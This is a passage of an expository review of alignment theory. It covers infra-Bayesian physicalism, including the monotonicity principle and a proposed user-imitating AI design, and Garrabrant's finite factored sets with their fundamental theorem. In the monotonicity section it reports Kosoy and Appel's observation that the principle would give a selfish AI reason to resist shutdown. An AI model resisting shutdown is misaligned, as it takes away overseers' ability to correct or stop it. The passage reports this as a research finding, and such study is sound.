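This method needs credal sets. Suppose the agent were certain that the output is "press" with probability exactly 1/2. If the universe sometimes didn't run the program, the test would allow changing the output to "press" in all those cases, which would raise the probability of "press" above 1/2. That would contradict the hypothesis, so the universe would have to run the program all the time, whatever the lamp did. Kosoy told a commenter that this is why ordinary probability theory isn't enough. The theory therefore gives infra-Bayesianism a use beyond the worst-case guarantees it was designed for.

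The transform may describe only the agent's knowledge and not the universe, because the theory counts the universe as running a program if the agent is certain of that program's output. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is physical, so once it has learned the output, the output is stored somewhere in the universe. They regard the question as open.

### How the agent finds itself

The agent's own program is on the list, so the agent is in the red room if the universe runs its program on the input "red". For an agent with a memory, the input is its whole history of actions and observations. A history counts as real only if the universe also ran the program at every earlier stage and the program chose the recorded actions. This excludes copies with false memories. If the agent also had to account for those copies when choosing its actions, it could not rely on its memory and so could not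 learn. To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its program follows the policy on all real histories and calculates the worst expected loss that its hypotheses still allow.

This answers one of Soares and Fallenstein's questions exactly. An environment contains the agent if it runs the agent's program, and a hypothesis may allow any number of copies, including none. An environment is now "simpler" if its physics has a shorter description, without bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel left open how to define a suitable prior. They score an agent by how rarely a policy drawn at random from some fixed distribution does at least as well. If one in 1,024 does, the agent scores 10 bits.

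Kosoy and Appel also proved that the transform behaves consistently. For example, describing the same physics in more detail can reveal more running programs but never rule any out. If an agent has a boundary between itself and its environment, the theory gives its policies the same expected losses as before, provided that nothing simulates the agent in situations that never arise. The losses can differ in Newcomb's problem, because if Omega predicts by simulating the agent, the simulation is also a run of the agent's program, and a selfish agent may count losses inside it as its own.

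These are exact statements with proofs, but they don't establish that the definitions are the right ones. Kosoy and Appel write that most of the justification for the bridge transform is its "pleasing mathematical properties". An Open Philanthropy reviewer had already made a similar complaint about "Inductive Coherence", that nobody had shown why its properties were the right ones. Kosoy and Appel also call their definition of a real history tentative, because only one result supports it. A regret bound would be better evidence. They expected an agent could achieve low regret if some experiment revealed the true hypothesis at little loss, but they had not proved even that.

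### Why more is never worse

The physical facts never rule out that the universe is running more programs than they reveal, so Murphy can assume that it is. Suppose the robot most wants to be in the green room, finds the red room painful, and would rather not exist than be there. The second column of the table below gives the losses that express these preferences. The third gives the losses the robot will in effect act on, because Murphy adds a copy of the robot in another room whenever that increases the loss.

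| Where the robot wakes up | Loss it would choose | Loss it acts on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 5 | 10 |
| Green room only | 0 | 6 |
| Red room only | 10 | 10 |
| Both rooms | 6 | 6 |

(This simplifies the theory a little, since programs can depend on one another, and physical facts can reveal part of an output.)

In the third column, the loss never rises when the universe runs more programs. Kosoy and Appel proved that any loss function can be replaced by one with this property without changing the agent's decisions, so they require it from the start and call the requirement the *monotonicity principle*. Suppose the robot must choose between not existing and a gamble with an 80% chance of the red room and a 20% chance of the green one. By its original preferences, it should choose not to exist, because the loss is 5 for not existing and 8 for the gamble. But it will take the gamble,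 because it acts on losses of 9.2 for the gamble and 10 for not existing.

For a selfish agent, then, no outcome is worse than death, and an extra copy of itself is never bad, however miserable the copy is. Kosoy and Appel note that this would give a selfish AI system a reason to resist shutdown. For an agent that cares about the whole world, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything, and creating another world can never do harm. But many people think some lives are worse than death and that it would be wrong to create a world containing nothing but suffering.

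About a year later, Kosoy wrote that the strongest objection to the theory was "the apparent contradiction between the monotonicity principle and the sort of preferences humans have". Every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. In the 2021 paper, Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists, since evolution had no reason to make them so. They also suggested that an agent may prefer death to the worst outcome because it can never rule out an afterlife. A third option was to accept the principle and its consequences. The first two might explain how people came to have such preferences, but they don't show how to build a machine that respects them.

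Kosoy and Appel argue that the principle might do little harm in practice. An AI system that had learned its user's preferences but had to obey the principle would go wrong mainly when its only options were to destroy everything or bring about something worse. By then, something else must already have failed. The system might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, but it would rarely have a reason to. Kosoy and Appel admit they may have overlooked other failures. Their argument is fairly persuasive for ordinary choices, but people also want a safe system to choose correctly in a disaster.

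Another possibility was that the theory itself was wrong. Stopping Murphy from adding programs would easily avoid the principle, but then a more detailed description of the same physics might no longer refine the agent's beliefs about which programs are running. Kosoy and Appel expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn. In 2025 Marcus Ogren reformulated the theory, now called formal computational realism, to remove the principle. A note added to Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a status report on the wider programme, describes the solution as "seemingly satisfactory". That caution is appropriate, because allowing an agent to have human preferences does not prove that it can learn, and the 2021 theory also lacked a regret bound.

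### Physicalist Superimitation

The status report also describes Physicalist Superimitation, a proposed design for an AI system that would work out what its user wants and pursue it better than the user could. The system would use the bridge transform to find which programs the universe runs, pick out those that are agents, and identify one of them as the user. It would then infer the user's goals from that program and pursue them. To identify the user, Kosoy suggests starting the system in a room where it and the user can observe each other, so that each quickly affects the other. The system would imitate the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it would have no reason to manipulate them.

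The bridge transform has an exact definition, and there is a tentative one for deciding which programs are agents. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A policy's agency is then

the length K of the simplest policy that achieves a goal at least as well − K(the goal and a prior)

for whichever goal and prior make this number largest. For example, if the simplest policy that plays chess as well as a given player takes 10,000 bits, and the goal and prior take 500, the player's agency is at least 9,500 bits. A rock scores about zero, because a trivial policy does just as well at whatever the rock might be "trying" to do.

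This definition partly answers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who argued that nobody can infer goals from behaviour alone, because any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Such a goal takes about as many bits to describe as the policy, so it adds nothing to the score. But a reader pointed out that the definition would give a low score to a short program that searches through an enormous number of plans, even though such a program can be a very capable agent. Kosoy agreed, and said that a realistic version would have to account for computing time.

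Nobody has defined the other steps exactly. To identify its user, the system would need a notion of one program's output causing another program to run. Kosoy thinks the theory contains a natural one, but the report does not define it. The system must also reason from beliefs like the user's. For this Kosoy relies on a conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will end up with similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. In a footnote, Kosoy concedes that the theory has no real rule for updating beliefs, so "end up with" has no exact meaning in general, and an outsider could not yet prove or refute the conjecture. Kosoy calls the whole protocol informal and hopes eventually to prove that it is aligned.

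### Two failures

Kosoy had stated another precise conjecture, about whether behaviour reveals goals. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is the ideal AIXI policy for two different utility functions, the functions must be equivalent around every possible history, meaning that one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

A reader raised two objections. The first was that applying an increasing function to every utility, such as squaring positive numbers, leaves the best outcome unchanged. Kosoy replied that such a function does change the expected utility of a gamble, and so can change which policy is best. The second was that one could keep the same policy while changing the utilities of situations it never reaches. For example, a Go player's strategy would stay the same if a position that never arises were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture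 was "obviously false" as stated, and gave a counterexample in which the utility becomes zero, its lowest value, after some action that the policy never takes, so the policy is still optimal.

A stranger could refute the conjecture in a comment and its author could confirm the refutation at once, as should be possible with a well-posed problem. Kosoy suggested ways to repair the conjecture. But the counterexample also exposes a difficulty for the protocol. A system meant to do better than its user will reach situations that the user's own choices would never lead to, and the user's behaviour may reveal least about what they want in those situations.

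The second failure concerned simplicity. An agent that prefers simple laws needs a language to write them in, so that it can compare their lengths. Kosoy had sketched a candidate, and harfe and Yegreg tried to complete it in *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023). In this language, "A and B" corresponds to the distributions that both A and B allow, and "A or B" to the smallest convex set containing every distribution that either allows. A *higher-order* version would also permit statements about statements. It required a mathematical setting in which all the operations are continuous, so that a slight change in the beliefs an operation combines cannot make the result jump.

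In the most natural setting, even "and" fails this requirement. harfe and Yegreg tried several other settings and reported that "we fail to find something that works". They had listed in advance what a solution had to satisfy, so they could recognise each failure, but they did not prove that no solution exists and could not tell whether the obstacle was technical or deeper. A simpler version works if it is limited to finite sets and excludes statements about statements. It can express all their examples, including a process that switches between two states with a small uncertainty about where it lands, so that the range of possible probabilities widens at every step.

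## What is a finite factored set, and what does its fundamental theorem prove?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism places an agent inside its world by looking for the agent's program. Scott Garrabrant began with another problem about agents that are part of the world, which is that their decisions seem circular. A chess player chooses a move because of its expected result, but the result depends on the move, so a diagram with arrows from causes to effects would contain a loop. Garrabrant told Filan (2021), in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, that such loops often come from confusing a thing with a rougher version of it. The player's idea of the result comes before the move, which comes before the result itself.

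Describing this requires a theory of cause and time that can represent both a thing and a rougher version of it. The standard theory uses causal graphs, which have trouble with such pairs. Garrabrant (2021) proposed a replacement in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*.

### Conditional independence and causal graphs

Two variables are *independent* if learning the value of one never changes the probabilities for the other, so P(x and y) = P(x) × P(y) for all values x and y. They are *conditionally independent* given a third variable if they are independent within each group of cases that share a value of the third. For example, children with bigger feet tend to know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age, but among children of the same age, foot size and vocabulary are roughly independent.

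Conditioning can also create a dependence. Suppose two people each flip a coin, and a bell rings if at least one coin lands heads. The flips are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees one coin showing tails knows that the other shows heads.

A *causal graph*, in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. A distribution *factorizes* over the graph if the probability of every complete outcome is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given the values of its parents.

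Pearl's test for reading independence off a graph is called *d-separation*. A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A variable in the middle of a path, such as age, normally blocks the path if it is in the set. But if both arrows on the path point into the variable, as with the bell, it blocks the path only if neither it nor anything it affects is in the set.

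Different graphs imply different independencies, so statistics can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow. The two coins are independent of each other, but each is correlated with the bell. No graph in which the bell causes one of the coins implies this pattern. The inference assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from a numerical accident. If there are only two variables and they are dependent, an arrow in either direction fits the data.

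### What the graphs take for granted

Garrabrant calls Pearl's theory a deep advance but argues that much of its power comes from a rarely mentioned assumption that somebody has supplied the list of variables before the inference starts. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may then reason correctly about the wrong variables. One could avoid this by starting with only a set of possible outcomes and considering every variable definable on it, but many of those variables are functions of one another, which Pearl's graphs handle badly.

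The trouble appears even in simple cases. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of numbers, their average, and a noisy measurement of the average. Suppose a computer averages the readings from ten thermometers and shows the result on a screen with a small random error. Someone who knows the average can't predict the screen any better by also learning the separate readings. The average is no extra help either to someone who already knows all the readings, because they can calculate it.

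In any graph, d-separation obeys the *intersection axiom*. If the average separates the readings from the screen, and the readings separate the average from the screen, then the screen must be separated from both together. But the screen depends on them, so no graph of these three variables has exactly the right independencies. An existing extension of d-separation to deterministic variables doesn't cover this case either.

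The obvious graph, with arrows from the readings to the average and from the average to the screen, still gives correct probabilities. Its only fault is that it doesn't faithfully represent the independencies, and leaving out the average often fixes this. That fix is harder to apply when the subject is how a detailed description relates to a rough one, as it is for the chess player.

Garrabrant told Filan that the deeper disagreement concerned "variable non-realism", the view that a variable is only the information it carries. On this view, if two variables always have the same value, it makes no sense to ask which of them influences a third. A defender of graphs might answer that someone could tamper with only one of two identical gauges. On Garrabrant's view, the set of possible outcomes should then include some in which the gauges differ, so they are no longer the same variable.

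### Factoring a set

A *partition* divides a set into non-empty parts that don't overlap and together cover the set. It is like a question about an element of the set, with one part for each answer. For the set of two-bit strings, {00, 01, 10, 11}, the question "What is the first bit?" gives the parts {00, 01} and {10, 11}. In Garrabrant's theory, a variable is a partition.

The set has 15 partitions, and three of them divide it into two pairs:

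- X is the first bit.
- Y is the second bit.
- Z is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. This is the "exclusive or" of X and Y, written X xor Y.

Any two of these determine the remaining one, so Y is also X xor Z.

A *factorization* is a set of partitions such that choosing one part from each always leaves exactly one outcome. X and Y form a factorization because each choice of a first and a second bit gives exactly one string. X and Z also form one. For example, if the first bit is 1 and the bits differ, the string must be 10. But X, Y and Z together do not, because no string has 0 for both bits and bits that differ. The definition excludes partitions with only one part, much as mathematicians leave out 1 when they factor a whole number.

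The four strings have four factorizations: X with Y, X with Z, Y with Z, and W alone, the partition that puts every string in its own part. A set of six elements has 61 factorizations, and a set of eight has 1,681. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not include these counts, and he added them in April 2021.

A *finite factored set* is a finite set together with one of its factorizations, whose partitions are called *factors*. When probabilities are involved, Garrabrant treats the factors as independent sources of randomness that determine everything else. Nothing about the four strings makes X and Y a better choice of factors than X and Z.

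### History, orthogonality and time

The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the factors are X and Z, the history of X is just {X}, but the history of Y is {X, Z}, because nobody can work out the second bit without both. The same variable has a different history under a different factorization:

| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of Z |
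| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X and Y | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} |
| X and Z | {X} | {X, Z} | {Z} |
| Y and Z | {Y, Z} | {Y} | {Z} |
| W alone | {W} | {W} | {W} |

A smallest set always exists because, as Garrabrant proves, if two different sets of factors are each enough to determine a variable, the factors they share are enough too. Suppose C and D are two such sets, and the outcomes s and t agree on every factor that C and D share. In a factored set, there is always a hybrid outcome that matches s on the factors in C and t on all the others. Since the hybrid matches s on C, the variable has the same value for both. The hybrid also matches t on all of D, because s and t agree on the factors D shares with C, so the variable has the same value for the hybrid and t. The variable therefore has the same value for s and t, which means the shared factors determine it.

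Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. One variable is *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, and *strictly before* it if the other's history also contains at least one more factor. In the talk transcribed in MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant compared a history to a past light cone, the region of space and time that could have influenced an event. If an earlier event can affect a later one, the earlier event's light cone lies inside the later one's.

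If the factors are X and Z, they are orthogonal and both are strictly before Y. If the factors are X and Y, they are orthogonal and both are strictly before Z. If W is the only factor, X, Y and Z have the same history, so no two of them are orthogonal and none is strictly before another.

In this kind of time, if the values of the factors become known one by one, in any order, a variable that is before another is always settled first or at the same moment. This has little to do with clocks. If someone copies the result of a coin flip into a notebook an hour later, with no chance of error, the flip and the note have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other. A rough version of a variable can never come after the full version, because anything that determines the full version also determines the rough one. The chess player's rough idea of the result can therefore come before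 the move, and the move can come before the result in all its detail.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a machine sets X to 1 with probability 0.3 and, independently, sets Z to 1 with probability 0.1. It then computes Y = X xor Z, so Y is a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. An observer who sees only X and Y will find these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X = 0 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
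| X = 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

A causal graph on X and Y alone can produce the same table of joint probabilities with the arrow in either direction. If the arrow runs from X to Y, X is 1 with probability 0.3, and Y is 1 with probability 0.1 when X is 0 and 0.9 when X is 1. If the arrow runs from Y to X, Y is 1 with probability 0.34, and X is 1 with probability about 0.045 when Y is 0 and about 0.794 when Y is 1.

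Garrabrant's method also uses Z, which the observer can calculate from X and Y. X and Z are independent, because they are both 1 with probability 0.03, which equals 0.3 × 0.1, and the other combinations also match. Y and Z are dependent, because they are both 1 with probability 0.07 rather than 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.034. X and Y are also dependent, because they are both 1 with probability 0.27 rather than 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102. Of the three factorizations with two factors, only the one with factors X and Z fits the table. The factorization with the single factor W fits any table, but it would make the independence of X and Z a coincidence.

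Suppose that it is no accident, so that X and Z really are orthogonal. Then X is strictly before Y in *every* factored set that could lie behind the data, including those with hidden factors that the observer never sees. The proof is short:

1. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of Z.
2. X and Z have no factor in common, so the whole history of X is in the history of Y.
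3. By the same argument, the whole history of Z is in the history of Y.
4. Z varies, so its history contains at least one factor, which the history of X does not. The history of Y is therefore strictly larger than that of X.

The error rates make this plausible. Y differs from X 10% of the time whatever the value of X, as expected if a single source of errors acts on a copy of X. In the other direction, X differs from Y about 4.5% of the time when Y is 0 and 20.6% when Y is 1. If Y came first, these two rates would have to be precisely balanced for X and Z to be independent.

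Others had already used this kind of asymmetry. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (2009) covers effects that equal a function of the cause plus independent noise, including sums that wrap around, the simplest of which is xor. It proves that such a model generally fits in only one direction if the cause is not uniformly distributed. The researcher has to assume the form of the noise in advance, whereas Garrabrant considers every variable on the set and finds Z among them.

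The inference fails if X is a fair coin. With X equal to 1 half the time and the same error rate, the probabilities become 0.45 when both bits are 0, 0.45 when both are 1, and 0.05 for each of the mixed cases. Exchanging X and Y now leaves the table unchanged. Y and Z are both 1 with probability 0.05, which is 0.5 × 0.1, so they are independent too. The same four steps therefore also prove that Y is strictly before X. The two conclusions can't both be true, so at least one of the independencies must be an accident, but the table doesn't show which. If X were 1 with probability 0.51, the asymmetry would return, but an observer would need tens of thousands of samples to detect it.

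Garrabrant told Filan that his theory, like Pearl's, treats a probability of exactly one half as a special coincidence. Filan objected that a computer can output only a tiny fraction of all numbers, so a rule that excludes special values might exclude everything a computer could believe. This objection goes too far, since 0.3 and 0.1 caused no trouble here. But there are reasons why one half is common. Coins are fair because their two sides are alike, and a reasoner who knows nothing that favours either of two answers will often give them equal probabilities. Garrabrant's paper lists the uniform distribution on four outcomes, where any two of X, Y and Z are independent, as a major obstacle to inferring causes from the probabilities that logical induction assigns to mathematical sentences. Such distributions would probably come up often there.

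### Conditional orthogonality

Garrabrant also needed a counterpart to conditional independence. The *conditional history* of a variable given an event E is the smallest set of factors H that meets two conditions:

1. Among the outcomes in E, the factors in H determine the variable.
2. If someone takes the values of the factors in H from one outcome in E, and the values of all other factors from another outcome in E, the result is always in E.

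Condition 2 catches connections that the event itself creates. Take X and Y as the factors, and let E be the event that the bits match, {00, 11}. The factor X is enough to determine X, but combining the first bit of 00 with the second bit of 11 gives 01, which isn't in E, so {X} fails condition 2. The conditional histories of X and Y are therefore both {X, Y}. The two bits are orthogonal, but once someone learns that they match, either one determines the other.

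Two variables are orthogonal *given* a third if, for every value of the third, their conditional histories have no factor in common. This can hold for variables that are not orthogonal unconditionally, just as children's shoe size and vocabulary become independent given age. Suppose the factors are three bits, T, M and N, and two instruments report T xor M and T xor N. The reports are not orthogonal, because both depend on T. But given T, their histories are {M} and {N}, which share no factor.

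The definition also works when one variable determines another. Given the ten thermometer readings, the average has only one possible value, so no factors are needed to determine it and its conditional history is empty. The average is therefore orthogonal to the screen given the readings, which is the independence that no graph could represent together with the others. In general, a variable is orthogonal to itself given another variable exactly when the other variable determines it.

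### The fundamental theorem

None of these definitions mentions probability. The fundamental theorem connects them to it. A distribution factorizes over a factored set if the factors are independent, so that the probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of its values on the factors. Let A, B and C be any variables on a finite factored set. Garrabrant proved that A and B are orthogonal given C if and only if, in every distribution that factorizes over the set,

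P(a and c) × P(b and c) = P(a and b and c) × P(c)

for all values a, b and c. This is the usual definition of conditional independence, written without division so that it still makes sense when P(c) is zero.

Independence that holds in every such distribution is called *structural independence* because it follows from the factorization, not from particular probabilities. The theorem therefore means that comparing histories finds all the structural independencies and nothing else. One direction is unsurprising, since variables that depend on separate, independent sources must be independent. The harder direction to prove is that if two variables share a factor, at least one distribution makes them dependent.

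To prove it, Garrabrant replaces the probabilities with unknowns. In the two-bit example with factors X and Z, write x₀ and x₁ for the two values of X, and z₀ and z₁ for the two values of Z. Each outcome becomes a product of two unknowns, and each event becomes the sum of its outcomes, which Garrabrant calls the event's *characteristic polynomial*:

| Event | Characteristic polynomial |
| --- | --- |
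| The whole set | (x₀ + x₁)(z₀ + z₁) |
| X = 1 | x₁(z₀ + z₁) |
| Z = 1 | z₁(x₀ + x₁) |
| Y = 1 | x₀z₁ + x₁z₀ |

Substituting actual probabilities turns each polynomial into the probability of its event. The test for whether X and Z are orthogonal compares two products. The first is the polynomial for X = 1 times the polynomial for Z = 1. The second is the polynomial for both together, x₁z₁, times the polynomial for the whole set. Both equal x₁z₁(x₀ + x₁)(z₀ + z₁), and the two products also match for the other values of X and Z, so X and Z are independent whatever the probabilities are.

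For Y = 1 and Z = 1, the two products differ by

z₀z₁(x₀ + x₁)(x₀ − x₁)

which is zero only if Z never varies or if x₀ = x₁. The second case is the fair coin. Y and Z are not orthogonal, and the algebra identifies exactly which distributions hide the fact.

The general proof has three stages. If A and B are orthogonal given C, each polynomial splits into one piece for the conditional history of A and one for the remaining factors, and the two products contain the same pieces.

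Suppose instead that A and B are conditionally independent in every distribution that factorizes over the set. We can substitute any positive numbers for the unknowns, because rescaling them gives such a distribution. The two products are therefore equal for all positive values of the unknowns, so they must be the same polynomial.

The last step is to derive orthogonality from the equal polynomials. Polynomials break down into irreducible pieces in essentially one way, much as whole numbers break down into primes. Since the products are equal, the polynomial for c divides the polynomial for "a and c" times the polynomial for "b and c". Each irreducible piece of the polynomial for c must then divide one of those two, just as a prime that divides a product of two numbers must divide one of them. So each piece divides either the polynomials for all values of A or those for all values of B. Each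 piece belongs to a particular group of factors, and Garrabrant shows that if the piece divides the polynomials for every value of A, its group plays no part in determining A once c is known. The same holds for B. Every group is therefore irrelevant to A or to B, so their conditional histories share no factors.

The test correctly fails for Y and Z. The piece z₀ + z₁ divides the polynomial for the whole set, but it divides neither x₀z₁ + x₁z₀ nor z₁(x₀ + x₁). This piece comes from the factor Z, which Y and Z share.

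Two variables that are not orthogonal are independent only when the factors' probabilities satisfy some equation that isn't always true. Probabilities chosen at random from a continuous range would have no chance of satisfying it. Such accidents are therefore rare in theory, but people do not always choose probabilities at random. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted by taking its xor with a string of fair random bits. The encrypted text is computed from the message, so the two are not orthogonal, but the text by itself reveals nothing about the message, which is the purpose of the encryption. Anyone who assumed that this independence reflected the structure behind the data would wrongly conclude that the message had no influence on the text.

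### Comparison with the theorem for graphs

Causal graphs have a similar theorem. A set of nodes Z d-separates sets X and Y if and only if X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes over the graph. That theorem covers only variables that are nodes in the graph, while Garrabrant's theorem covers every variable defined on the set, including averages, xors and rough summaries.

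The older theorem follows from the newer one. Garrabrant and colleagues translate a graph into a factored set by giving each node one factor for every combination of its parents' values. They prove that nodes are d-separated in the graph exactly when they are conditionally orthogonal in the factored set, and that one node is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly before the other. They also prove that some distributions perfectly match a factored set but no graph on the same variables.

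Translating a graph with a single arrow from X to Y gives three factors: X, the value Y takes if X is 0, and the value Y takes if X is 1. These allow two unrelated error rates, so Z depends on all three factors and is not orthogonal to X. So an arrow from X to Y explains the independence of X and Z in the example no better than an arrow from Y to X does. The explanation is that X and Z both feed into Y, which a graph can also represent if the modeller thinks to add Z.

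The theorem is as definite as any in this field, though its proof requires a finite set. It also avoids the complaint made about "Inductive Coherence", that nobody had shown why its properties were the right ones. Garrabrant was trying to generalize d-separation, so readers who know why d-separation is useful can understand his aim and check whether he succeeded.

The theorem is about orthogonality, though, so the claims about time need a further argument. Garrabrant proves that one variable is before another exactly when it is orthogonal to everything the other is orthogonal to, so the order of variables depends only on orthogonality, which the theorem ties to probability. Whether that order should be called "time" is a philosophical question. Garrabrant and colleagues think it should, but they leave the argument outside the scope of their paper.

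## Can finite factored sets recover the order of events from data?

If the factored set is known, comparing its variables' histories gives their order. A researcher with data sees only how often each outcome occurs and has to infer the factors from that. Garrabrant stated this inference problem exactly and solved two small cases by hand. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a general method for solving it or a test on real data.

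### What counts as an inference

Garrabrant works with models of the observed outcomes rather than looking for their one true factorization, because situations can differ in ways that no observation reveals. A *model* of a set of outcomes Ω is a factored set together with a function f that sends each of its elements to an outcome in Ω. Several elements may map to the same outcome, so a model can contain hidden factors. Every variable on Ω is also a variable on the factored set, because f sends each element to an outcome where the variable has a definite value. Every variable on Ω therefore has a history in the model.

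The evidence is an *orthogonality database*, a list of claims that certain variables are or are not orthogonal given others. The database implies that X comes before Y if X is strictly before Y in every model that satisfies all the claims. In the earlier example with two bits, where Z is the xor of X and Y, the claims that X is orthogonal to Z and that Z varies were enough to imply that X comes before Y.

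If one model fits a database, infinitely many do, because one can always add factors that f ignores. Establishing an order therefore requires a proof that covers all of these models, since they can't all be checked one at a time.

### A chain of three bits

Garrabrant's harder example, in *Finite Factored Sets: Inferring Time* (2021), adds a third bit, Q. Suppose Y is an unreliable copy of X, as before, and Q is an unreliable copy of Y. A causal graph can show this as a chain of arrows from X to Y to Q. This chain implies that X and Q are independent given Y, but so do the reversed chain and a graph in which Y causes both X and Q. Statistics on X, Y and Q as nodes therefore can't distinguish the three graphs.

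The database again brings in Z, the xor of X and Y:

| Orthogonal | Not orthogonal |
| --- | --- |
| X and Z | X and Q |
| X and Q, given Y | Z and Q |
| Z and Q, given Y | Q and itself, given Y |

The last entry means that Y does not completely determine Q. From these six claims Garrabrant proves that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Q. Write H(X) for the history of X. The proof goes roughly as follows:

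1. As in the two-bit case, H(X) and H(Z) share no factor, and H(Y) consists of the two together. X is therefore strictly before Y.
2. Once Y is known, X and Z determine each other. If someone takes only some of the factors in H(Y) from one outcome and the rest from another, the mixture can have the wrong value of Y. The definition of conditional history forbids this, so given Y, the conditional history of any variable contains all of H(Y) or none of it.
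3. X still varies when Y is known, and only factors in H(Y) affect it. Its conditional history must then be all of H(Y). Since X and Q are orthogonal given Y, the conditional history of Q contains none of H(Y).
4. The factors in H(Y) can therefore affect Q only by changing Y. At least one of them does affect Q, because X and Q are not orthogonal. So there is some setting of the remaining factors at which Q changes whenever Y changes. Every factor in H(Y) can change Y, so every one of them can change Q, and H(Q) contains all of H(Y).
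5. Y does not determine Q, so H(Q) contains at least one more factor, and Y is strictly before Q.

To show that the six claims don't contradict one another, Garrabrant gave a model with 12 elements for the eight outcomes, in which a hidden factor sets the third bit to 0, sets it to 1, or makes it copy the second. A reader found a simpler model whose factors are X, Z and whether the second and third bits match. Both models fit the six claims and give the same order, but they differ in how the third bit is determined.

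### Getting the claims from data

No amount of data can show that two variables are exactly independent, though enough data can show that they are dependent. Suppose that Y is wrong 10% of the time when X is 0 and 11% when X is 1, and that X is 1 in 30% of cases. Then X and Z are slightly dependent, and the proof that X comes before Y does not apply. After 1,000 observations, the difference between the two error rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the researcher would usually miss the dependence.

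Relying on dependences alone doesn't avoid this. If the database contains no orthogonality claims, a model with a single factor satisfies it, and in that model no non-constant variable is strictly before another.

Even an exact independence may be an accident. Any two yes-or-no variables that each divide a population in half behave like the fair coin in the earlier example. Being above the median height and being above the median age are each independent of their xor, however closely height and age are related. The researcher can't tell which of the two independences to drop.

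*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) raises a more general doubt about methods that depend on exact independence. Structural principles can sometimes justify assuming exact independence, but that justification becomes less plausible as systems get more complex. Nearly deterministic relations also cause difficulties. Factored sets handle exact functions well, but if a variable differs from a function of other variables in one case in a million, the model needs an extra factor, which data will rarely reveal.

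A researcher would also have a great many claims to check. Garrabrant counts every partition of the outcomes as a variable. Three bits have eight possible outcomes, which can be partitioned in 4,140 ways, so a complete database would have to classify about 71 billion triples of variables. Many are trivial or duplicates, but testing the rest one by one on a finite sample would produce many wrong answers.

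Sometimes there are no useful independences to find. Garrabrant points out that if a model has far more elements than outcomes, and f is chosen at random, there will probably be no orthogonality among the observed variables, apart from trivial cases where one variable is a rougher version of another, because each variable will typically depend on every factor.

He suggests a way round this that uses no independences. Ten independent yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which can be mapped at random onto 20 outcomes. An arbitrary distribution over 20 outcomes has 19 free parameters, but one that comes from the ten factors has at most ten, one for each factor's probability. The distributions that the factors can produce therefore form a surface of at most ten dimensions within the 19-dimensional space of all distributions, and its shape might reveal something about the factors. The idea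 is promising, but Garrabrant offered it as a direction for research and gave no procedure.

Researchers sometimes see only filtered data, and the filter can create dependences, as the bell did for the two coins earlier. Garrabrant's definition requires every element of a model to produce an outcome, so it cannot directly represent cases that the filter removed. He proposed letting f be undefined for some elements, which would weaken the inferences.

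### No general procedure

Even with a perfect database, it is unclear whether a computer could always determine if the database implies a given order. A search through larger and larger models will eventually find a counterexample if the order isn't implied, but will run forever if it is. A limit on how large a model one needs to consider, given the number of outcomes, would let the search end, but Garrabrant did not have one. One could also search for proofs like the one above, but he didn't know whether that could be made efficient.

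Matthias Mayer, who has done much of the later mathematical work on the theory, said he was writing up a proof that the finite problem is decidable. He was replying to *Using finite factored sets for causal representation*, a post about whether an algorithm could learn objects and physics from a video, or find hidden concepts in a language model. Mayer expected to start on efficient inference next. His posts include later work on infinite spaces but no proof of decidability, and no algorithm for videos or language models seems to have followed.

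### What the 2024 papers added

Two papers from December 2024 put the theory on a firmer mathematical basis. *Factored space models*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, presents the theory to causality researchers and focuses mainly on variables at different levels of abstraction. For example, a camera records pixels, but the causes of interest may be the positions of objects, which are functions of the pixels.

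The paper also restates the two-bit inference in the language of *structural causal models*, in which an equation calculates each variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. Mayer explains that if the independence of X and Z follows from the equations, and not from a coincidence in the probabilities, then X is an ancestor of Y in the graph that the equations define. This makes the result easier to accept for someone who doubts that Garrabrant's "time" is really time, because the conclusion is about causes in Pearl's sense. But the result still depends on the premise that the independence isn't a coincidence, which the data can't confirm.

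The second paper, Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence*, extends the theory to infinite sets. Many quantities, such as temperature, vary continuously, and Garrabrant hoped that an infinite version could also describe continuous time. In 2021 he conjectured that the fundamental theorem would still hold for finitely many factors if each could have infinitely many values. Mayer later proved a theorem of this kind. It states that two events are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent.

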